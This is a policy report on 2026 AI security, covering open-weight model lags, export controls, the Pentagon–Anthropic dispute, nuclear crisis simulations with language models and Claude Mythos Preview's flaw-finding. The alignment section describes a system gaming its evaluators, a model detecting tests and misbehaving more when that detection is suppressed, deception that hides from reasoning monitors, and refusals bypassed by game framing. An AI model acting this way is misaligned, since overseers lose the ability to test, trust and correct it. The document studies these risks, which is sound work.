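Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between the public sale of the first closed model to reach a given overall score and the public release of the parameters of a model that matches it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a comparison of hacking and other cybersecurity skills by the research group Epoch AI.

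| Open-weight model | Ability compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | general | 130 days | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | cybersecurity | about 4 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | general | 95 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity | 6–7 months, as of October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | 64 days | Raschka |

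Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the usual general lag for open models at about four months. Estimates differ because they use different tests and because a lag keeps growing until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December.

Schneier is right about the size of the lead, but he overrated K3, which he said rivalled the American models. It did far worse than they did at hacking. He makes a better technical point about the harness, the software that gives a model tools and directs its work. He notes that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's results in finding flaws with a smaller model and a more elaborate harness. CAISI tested V4 Pro with a simple standard harness, so a skilled attacker may get more out of an open model than CAISI did. The attacker could improve a closed model in the same way, if the company let them use it.

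A lag of a few months is worth a lot to a company like Google, which can fix its browser and send the update to most users within days, but much less to a small water utility with old equipment and no security staff. Meserole expects such places to suffer most as attacks become cheap. Finding 10,000 flaws is only the first step, since someone has to write each fix and everyone affected has to install it. The repair of DNA screening took ten months, longer than most of the lags in the table, even though it involved only a small number of cooperative companies.

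Delay also works only if the right defenders have the better model in the meantime. Hugging Face did not have it, and Schneier's complaint about that is valid even if his argument against all controls is wrong. The reasonable policy is to restrict the strongest models briefly, give a wide range of defenders access to them, and plan for a time when everyone has similar models.

### China's draft export controls

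Beijing has legal power over DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai that Washington lacks. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and large computing clusters. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, an AsiaOne report from that month.

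The draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model on computers abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use it through a website or app. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

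Schneier's objection that controls stop at the border would be weaker if the two countries with most of the strongest models both restricted them. The draft does not go that far. It would let Beijing hold back a future model, but its special treatment of open-source releases suggests that Beijing expects them to continue. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft appeared.

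## Commercial models in military use and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025, while Washington was trying to slow the spread of capable models abroad, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept, an American news site, later sued for the paperwork and received more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage" or "enhance military decision making", for purposes from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis for AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

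Eighteen months earlier, this would have broken OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that both companies banned military applications outright. The Pentagon had already tested five language models as planners in a simulated conflict in 2023.

### What the military does with the models

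Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, according to The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication. Carlos Perez, a director at the security firm TrustedSec, told the publication that the military already uses AI in operations, mainly for intelligence and planning and largely through platforms from companies such as Palantir. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, concluded that AI had influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts. The contracts list the purposes of the AI but not the operations it was used in, and many pages are heavily redacted, so readers cannot tell from them how much weight any commander gave to a model's answer.

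OpenAI's contract allows access only through the cloud, so nobody can build its models into a weapon or sensor. An enemy would also try to cut the connection early in a war. For both reasons, these models are more useful at headquarters than at the front.

A military customer may find a commercial model's refusals inconvenient. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that they agreed to this. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), OpenAI says the document containing the phrase was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. But the same account says that The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and that a government lawyer first confirmed this one was signed and in force.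 The government withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon clearly asked for such a tool, but it is less certain what terms it got.

### How the dispute began

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contract still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on a later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

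On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Defense contractors could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work either. The Cipher Brief notes that the government had reserved this power for foreign adversaries and had never used it against an American company.

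President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic, but the lawsuits had put that order on hold by April. By then, civilian officials wanted Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found so many software flaws. Axios' *Scoop* describes a White House meeting that month between Amodei, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. One US official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. In June, while the military was getting rid of Anthropic's products, Washington restricted foreigners' access to two of the company's models through export controls that lasted eighteen days.

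The 180 days ran out in early September. On September 11, the Pentagon still expected to need until October to move all its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even with its resources, the Pentagon needed more than half a year to replace a model that its staff had built into their work.

### Two courts, two answers

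Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The company won the first case in August. A federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

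On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about security in government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" and so stop the model from doing work the department considered necessary and authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about whether Claude was dangerous to the government at all.

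On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request, and *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) quotes their warning that the decision will "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse bases this on the three major pro-executive panel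 rulings that the full court has reversed since 2018, a small sample.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a government, Congress can change the law, and courts can stop an illegal operation, but nobody elected Anthropic. Someone also has to interpret a ban on "mass surveillance", and an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's lawyers to do it. An army has to know that its equipment will work when needed, which is harder with AI than with a rifle or a truck because the developer decides in training what the model will refuse and can change this in the next version.

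Anthropic's best argument is that the developer knows better than any customer where its product fails, and engineers in other industries routinely tell buyers what a machine cannot safely do. A chatbot's wrong answer is usually harmless because a person can check it, but a weapon that acts alone may leave no time for checking. The Pentagon also had three other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the country undefended. Limiting a new technology to lawful uses may also be a weak safeguard, because legislators can't forbid a use that no one has thought of yet.

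The safety argument applies much better to autonomous weapons than to surveillance. A language model can probably sort through citizens' messages competently, which is why people worry about this use. Anthropic objects to the use itself, and an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to decide whether to allow it, though the company may still decline to take part. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to apply a label that also restricts what other contractors may use.

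The label could also make it harder for governments to learn about risks, because they depend on what developers tell them. If a supplier loses its military business after insisting that its product is unfit for a task, others may not disclose similar limits. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that is hawkish on China, told The Cipher Brief that treating companies like Anthropic this way was "a strategic gift to Beijing".

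### Language models in simulated crises

A model that only advises can still affect whether a crisis becomes a war. Rivera and colleagues point out that officials with too much information and too little time may start to approve its recommendations with hardly any thought. What models recommend therefore matters, and several research groups have tested it in simulated crises.

Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models from 2023 play all eight nations in an invented world. A game lasted 14 simulated days, and they ran ten games from each of three starting situations. Every day each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and the prompts did not mention that the world was a simulation. All five models escalated early on, even when the game began without a conflict, and they tended to build up their armies. Nuclear strikes made up about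 7% of actions for a version of GPT-4 without ordinary safety training, which once justified a strike by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." For the four models with that training, the figure was about 0.2% at most, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate experiment with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two nuclear-armed rivals modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out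 nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones aimed at military forces. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding something to the opponent, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

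In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time to the other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of the time. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have judged the model cautious.

Real leaders, unlike the models in Payne's simulation, have advisers, allies and families, and they know that the missiles are real. His scoring also rewarded aggression, because whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that played well would therefore avoid concessions. He included no human players, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation people would have produced under the same rules. Payne accepts that the scenarios are artificial and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and says no one is proposing to let language models make nuclear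 decisions.

The rules cannot explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, but when Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn four. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

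In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice directly instead of having them play a game. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has built decision software for the military. They wrote 151 scenarios with experts in international relations and varied which country the model was advising. They gave each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. Those rates are far below the ones in Payne's games, which suggests that his rules and the long build-up of each game contributed substantially to his higher rates.

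Their most useful result is that when they asked a model the same question about escalation five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. An official who asks once and gets a confident recommendation would not know that a second attempt might produce a different one. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a contest over an invented resource. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several of the nine refused when asked outright whether to launch, but all of them took part once the question was presented as a move in an academic game. This makes refusals a less reliable safeguard and the games less certain evidence of how models would answer in a real crisis.

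The models in these studies are all older than those on sale in December 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. But the armed forces can cheaply repeat such tests on any model before they buy it. They should ask each question many times, with and without a deadline, because a single cautious answer is weak evidence that a model is consistently cautious.

### Alignment in military systems

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An aligned system pursues the goals its operators intended. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), published three weeks after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk, argues that misalignment differs from the ordinary unreliability that armies already test for.

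Improving an unreliable system reduces its mistakes, but improving a misaligned system may make it worse, because it becomes better at the wrong task. In one experiment, developers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects and had people judge its success through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Similarly, a targeting system that has learned to recognise the wrong things will find more of them as it becomes more capable. Misalignment can also stay hidden during testing if the wrong goal happens to produce the right behaviour.

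Newer models are harder to test because they can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated this more than 80% of the time, compared with under 10% for the previous model. The model misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it linked to this recognition. CNAS acknowledged that many of the worst results came from contrived scenarios and that misbehaviour in actual use had been milder.

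CNAS thinks the danger of models misbehaving may be greater in war. Combat produces situations that nobody included in training, and an enemy will deliberately create more of them. Commercial developers also train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas military work can require secrecy, deception and force when properly authorized. A model that learns to deceive the enemy must not start deceiving its own commanders. CNAS says there has been little research on whether military settings make models misbehave more, so this argument is mostly by analogy.

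CNAS advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another and a hidden fault in one does not affect every system. It also recommends exercises in which experts act as a model working against its operators, to test whether the controls would catch it. It warns buyers against simply penalising developers when a model's written reasoning shows signs of deception, because training can remove the signs and leave the deception. The Pentagon could still buy from two independent developers without Anthropic, but it has given up one whose approach to alignment differs from its rivals'.

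### What governments have agreed on human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has made some kind of statement that people will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements concern the final decision and do not stop a model from writing the assessment that a president reads beforehand.

The United States and China began to discuss AI more regularly in 2026. Around President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent announced a joint protocol on best practices, meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. After another summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) If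 one country's AI system did something that looked like an attack, officials could use the channel to explain it before the other side responded. That would help only if they noticed the incident quickly and the other side believed them.

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke afterwards of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

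Without a written text, outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides meant the same thing. "Involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a list of targets after glancing at it for a few seconds is still involved. A written agreement would have to define which decisions it covers and what the human must do. Even then, neither country could easily check what software the other runs on its classified networks.

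## Claude Mythos Preview: a model that finds software flaws, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, five weeks after Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to sell to the public. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

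A flaw here is a mistake that lets an outsider crash a program, read its data or take it over. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw. Security experts call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old zero-day in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another, 16 years old, in the video software FFmpeg, where automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

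Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before other developers built equally capable models. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

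Outsiders could check little of this at first. Anthropic's own staff wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so publishing them would have helped attackers. For some flaws, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the hidden report, so that readers can later confirm that nobody has changed the report. The figure of thousands also relied mostly on the model's own grading. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

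### How general training produced the ability

Carlini and colleagues say that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking model. To fix an ordinary bug, a programmer works out what the code does with unexpected input, guesses at the cause, runs the program to test the guess, and tries again. Someone looking for a security flaw does much the same thing. A model that can keep this up for hours, across a program too large for one person to remember, will find mistakes that people have missed.

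Claude's ability to build exploits improved suddenly. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its best model on sale, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox browser flaws that Mozilla had since fixed. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced a working exploit 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

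In February, OpenAI had rated a model as "high capability" for cybersecurity for the first time, and Opus 4.6, released the same week, was already finding unknown flaws in real software. These were signs of what was coming, but the size of the jump in building exploits was a surprise. Other developers could expect a similar jump, because they were all trying to make their models better at programming. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that open-weight models would catch up at finding flaws in about six months, and GLM-5.3 arrived after about four.

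### What UK AISI's tests measured

UK AISI tested the model before its launch and describes two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The simpler kind is a puzzle in which the model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

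Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack requires many in sequence, so UK AISI also used the 32-step simulated company network on which it later tested Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

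A few weeks later the institute tested a newer version of the model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. According to a later review by the research group Epoch AI, Glasswing's members had been using the newer version since 7 April. The first government results therefore came from a weaker version than the one some 50 organisations already had.

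As in the Kimi K3 test, the simulated networks had no active defenders, so UK AISI again concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone got it into the network. The tests may have understated the model's abilities, because they limited how much text it could process in each attempt, and results were still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could let it run longer.

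### How the US government found out

Anthropic told officials about the model before it told the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that by about 10 March the company was warning the US government of a new model that greatly increased the risk of cyberattacks. This was within days of the Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products.

The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March. A wrong setting in the software behind Anthropic's website had let anyone search close to 3,000 of the company's unpublished files. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of them, a draft announcement that called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was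 privately telling senior officials to expect a higher risk of large attacks that year.

About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with Amodei, the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the heads of two security companies. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the two officials asked how secure the models were and how to respond to cyberattacks. According to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, Vance's message was "We all need to work together on this."

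On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names the chiefs of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners, could not attend. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Three days later, the Bank of Canada met Canada's main banks to discuss Mythos.

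Access inside the government was uneven. On 21 April Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American banks, power plants and other essential services, did not have access to the model, although Anthropic had briefed it. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's own label. CAISI was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was still negotiating. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) describes a dispute over authority in which Bessent complained that a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

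The government's early knowledge seems to have come almost entirely from Anthropic. The company decided when to brief officials, what to tell them and which organisations would get the model. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic was "agreeing to hold back" the model until officials had "figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic presented the decision to hold the model back as its own, and even Hassett described an agreement rather than an order. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the most striking thing was "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors".

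Anthropic behaved well by most standards, even while it was fighting the government in court, but it also had its own reasons to do so. Warning officials can help a company earn their trust, and publicity about an unusually powerful new model can help it sell AI. Another developer might have neither incentive, for example if it feared that a warning would delay a profitable launch. A well-meaning company can also make mistakes. Anthropic was holding details of thousands of unrepaired flaws, and it had just left its announcement of the model on an open server.

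### Was the danger exaggerated?

Many people suspected that Anthropic was advertising. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called the alarm "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s*. He was replying to a post by Aisle, the security company whose work Schneier also cites.

Aisle's experiment was narrower than its fame suggests. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Fort states that this does not show that such models can find and exploit the flaws by themselves, because someone had already picked the relevant code out of a very large program. When he later gave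 six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, only one reliably recognised that the flaw was gone. So many false alarms waste the time of the people who have to check them.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a harder trial by another company, Semgrep. Semgrep pointed several models, including Opus 4.6, at the files containing the two flaws and asked them to look for problems. None found either flaw. The essay adds that Aisle sells a competing product and that Schneier advises the company. Fort's broader argument is still reasonable. Like Schneier, he thinks the harness matters as much as the model, and he also thinks many cheap models searching everywhere can substitute for one brilliant model searching in a few places.

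The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 troubled more people. That model was on public sale by early May, scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many security tests, and caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons why the models looked similar. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, and several of the tests were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher.

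Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on harder tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with about three months for GPT-5.5. These estimates are very uncertain, and their plausible ranges (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months) overlap. GPT-5.5 was also much cheaper to run, so it was probably the better choice for most everyday security work.

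Nearly all of those tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and the evidence on finding them is more mixed. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer program used in a vast number of products, and curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already scanned it. In Firefox, which is far larger, Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in April.

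Epoch AI counted 142% more serious flaws across 21 large organisations in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. It notes that these organisations had also just received a lot of free computing and a strong reason to look for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

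The sceptics were therefore partly right about the claim that got the most attention. Anthropic's announcement led with the number and age of the flaws, which are weaker evidence that this particular model was dangerous than its ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that this ability had worried Anthropic most, and it is a good reason to restrict the model. But organisations outside Glasswing did not have to wait, because cheaper models on public sale could already have found many of their flaws.

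### Who gets early access

Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members mainly by how much important software they control. A repair to Windows or Chrome protects hundreds of millions of people, so this was a sensible place to start, but it favoured companies that already had large security teams. Some security experts and open-source developers told Nolan that Anthropic should release the model to everyone, so that all defenders could use it. A general release would also have given the model to attackers on the same day, and an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw.

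Searching for more flaws was also of limited use without more people to fix them. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, but it still widened the programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. In May, OpenAI had similarly offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, as Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply to.

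Organisations with few security staff remained exposed. In August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and similar organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI (Pacifici, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*).

The Treasury meeting raised the separate problem of how a government should pass on a warning. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article by Ovais Rehman Shah on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, points out that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The bank chiefs left with a serious warning but no indication of what they were now legally expected to do. If one of the banks later suffers a major attack, shareholders may argue that its directors ignored a red flag, investors may say that its public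 filings left out a known risk, and the Federal Trade Commission may call its security unreasonable given the warning. In each case, a court would have to rely on participants' memories of the meeting.

Shah wants the financial regulators and CISA to issue joint guidance with four parts:

- It would describe in advance the conditions that justify such a meeting, such as a credible finding that a model is much better than earlier tools at discovering or exploiting flaws.
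- It would specify who must attend, including the heads of the most important banks and of major energy and healthcare organisations.
- The agencies would send everyone who attended a confidential written summary.
- Each organisation would pass the summary to its board's risk committee and record what it did in response.

Officials may prefer to leave no record, because courts can demand documents and a written warning can limit what an agency can do later. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions, which the agencies can neither see nor correct. His proposal would require few resources and would not slow an urgent meeting, since the summary comes afterwards. But it applies only once officials have a credible assessment of the model, which they had in April because Anthropic had offered it.

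Rosen and Covino deal with that earlier step in *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to combine secret intelligence with what CAISI learns from companies and outside testers, then pass warnings to CISA and other agencies that defend networks. They argue that programmes like Glasswing give defenders an advantage only if information about flaws also moves quickly between agencies. CISA's position in April supports their argument. Essential services would normally turn to CISA for advice, and it had to give that advice without having used the model.

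They also ask Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year, less than the value of the free use Anthropic offered Glasswing's members. With that money and legal standing, CAISI could negotiate agreements to test models that companies keep for internal use. Its existing agreements appear to cover only models that a company intends to release, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model it doesn't plan to release may never have to show that model to a government tester.

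## How well AI capabilities and their effects have been forecast

In June 2026, two months after the Treasury summoned the bank chiefs over Claude Mythos Preview, a US House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Meserole, the head of the developers' industry body, testified that the hacking abilities of the latest models "should not have come as a surprise". In his view, they continued a trend that was nearly two years old. If so, governments had plenty of warning time and didn't use most of it.

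Meserole's main evidence was a forecast from early 2025 about SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. The best score was then roughly 60%, and the forecast was 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview reached 93% in April. He also pointed to flaws that AI had already found in real software. An AI agent found one in the database program SQLite in 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 with commercial models in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20 that summer.

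The software forecast was good, but Meserole left out the same researchers' forecast for hacking. They expected the top score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to be 66% in January 2026 and to reach 90% around December. Meserole himself told the subcommittee that Mythos Preview had completed every Cybench task by April, so officials who planned around the hacking forecast would have been about eight months late. April was the earliest month in the researchers' 95% range for reaching 90%.

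### How the 2025 forecast worked

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made their predictions in two steps. They started with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into a rating like a chess player's. Among the best models of their time, the rating had risen in nearly a straight line with release date, so the researchers extended the line. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a test score:

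rating = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

The researchers estimated the numbers a, b, c and d from past models, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The curve is S-shaped because a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%. It rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

To check the method, they sorted 38 older models, with known scores on six other tests, into four groups by release date. They predicted the scores of each group after the first from curves fitted to all the earlier groups. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date.

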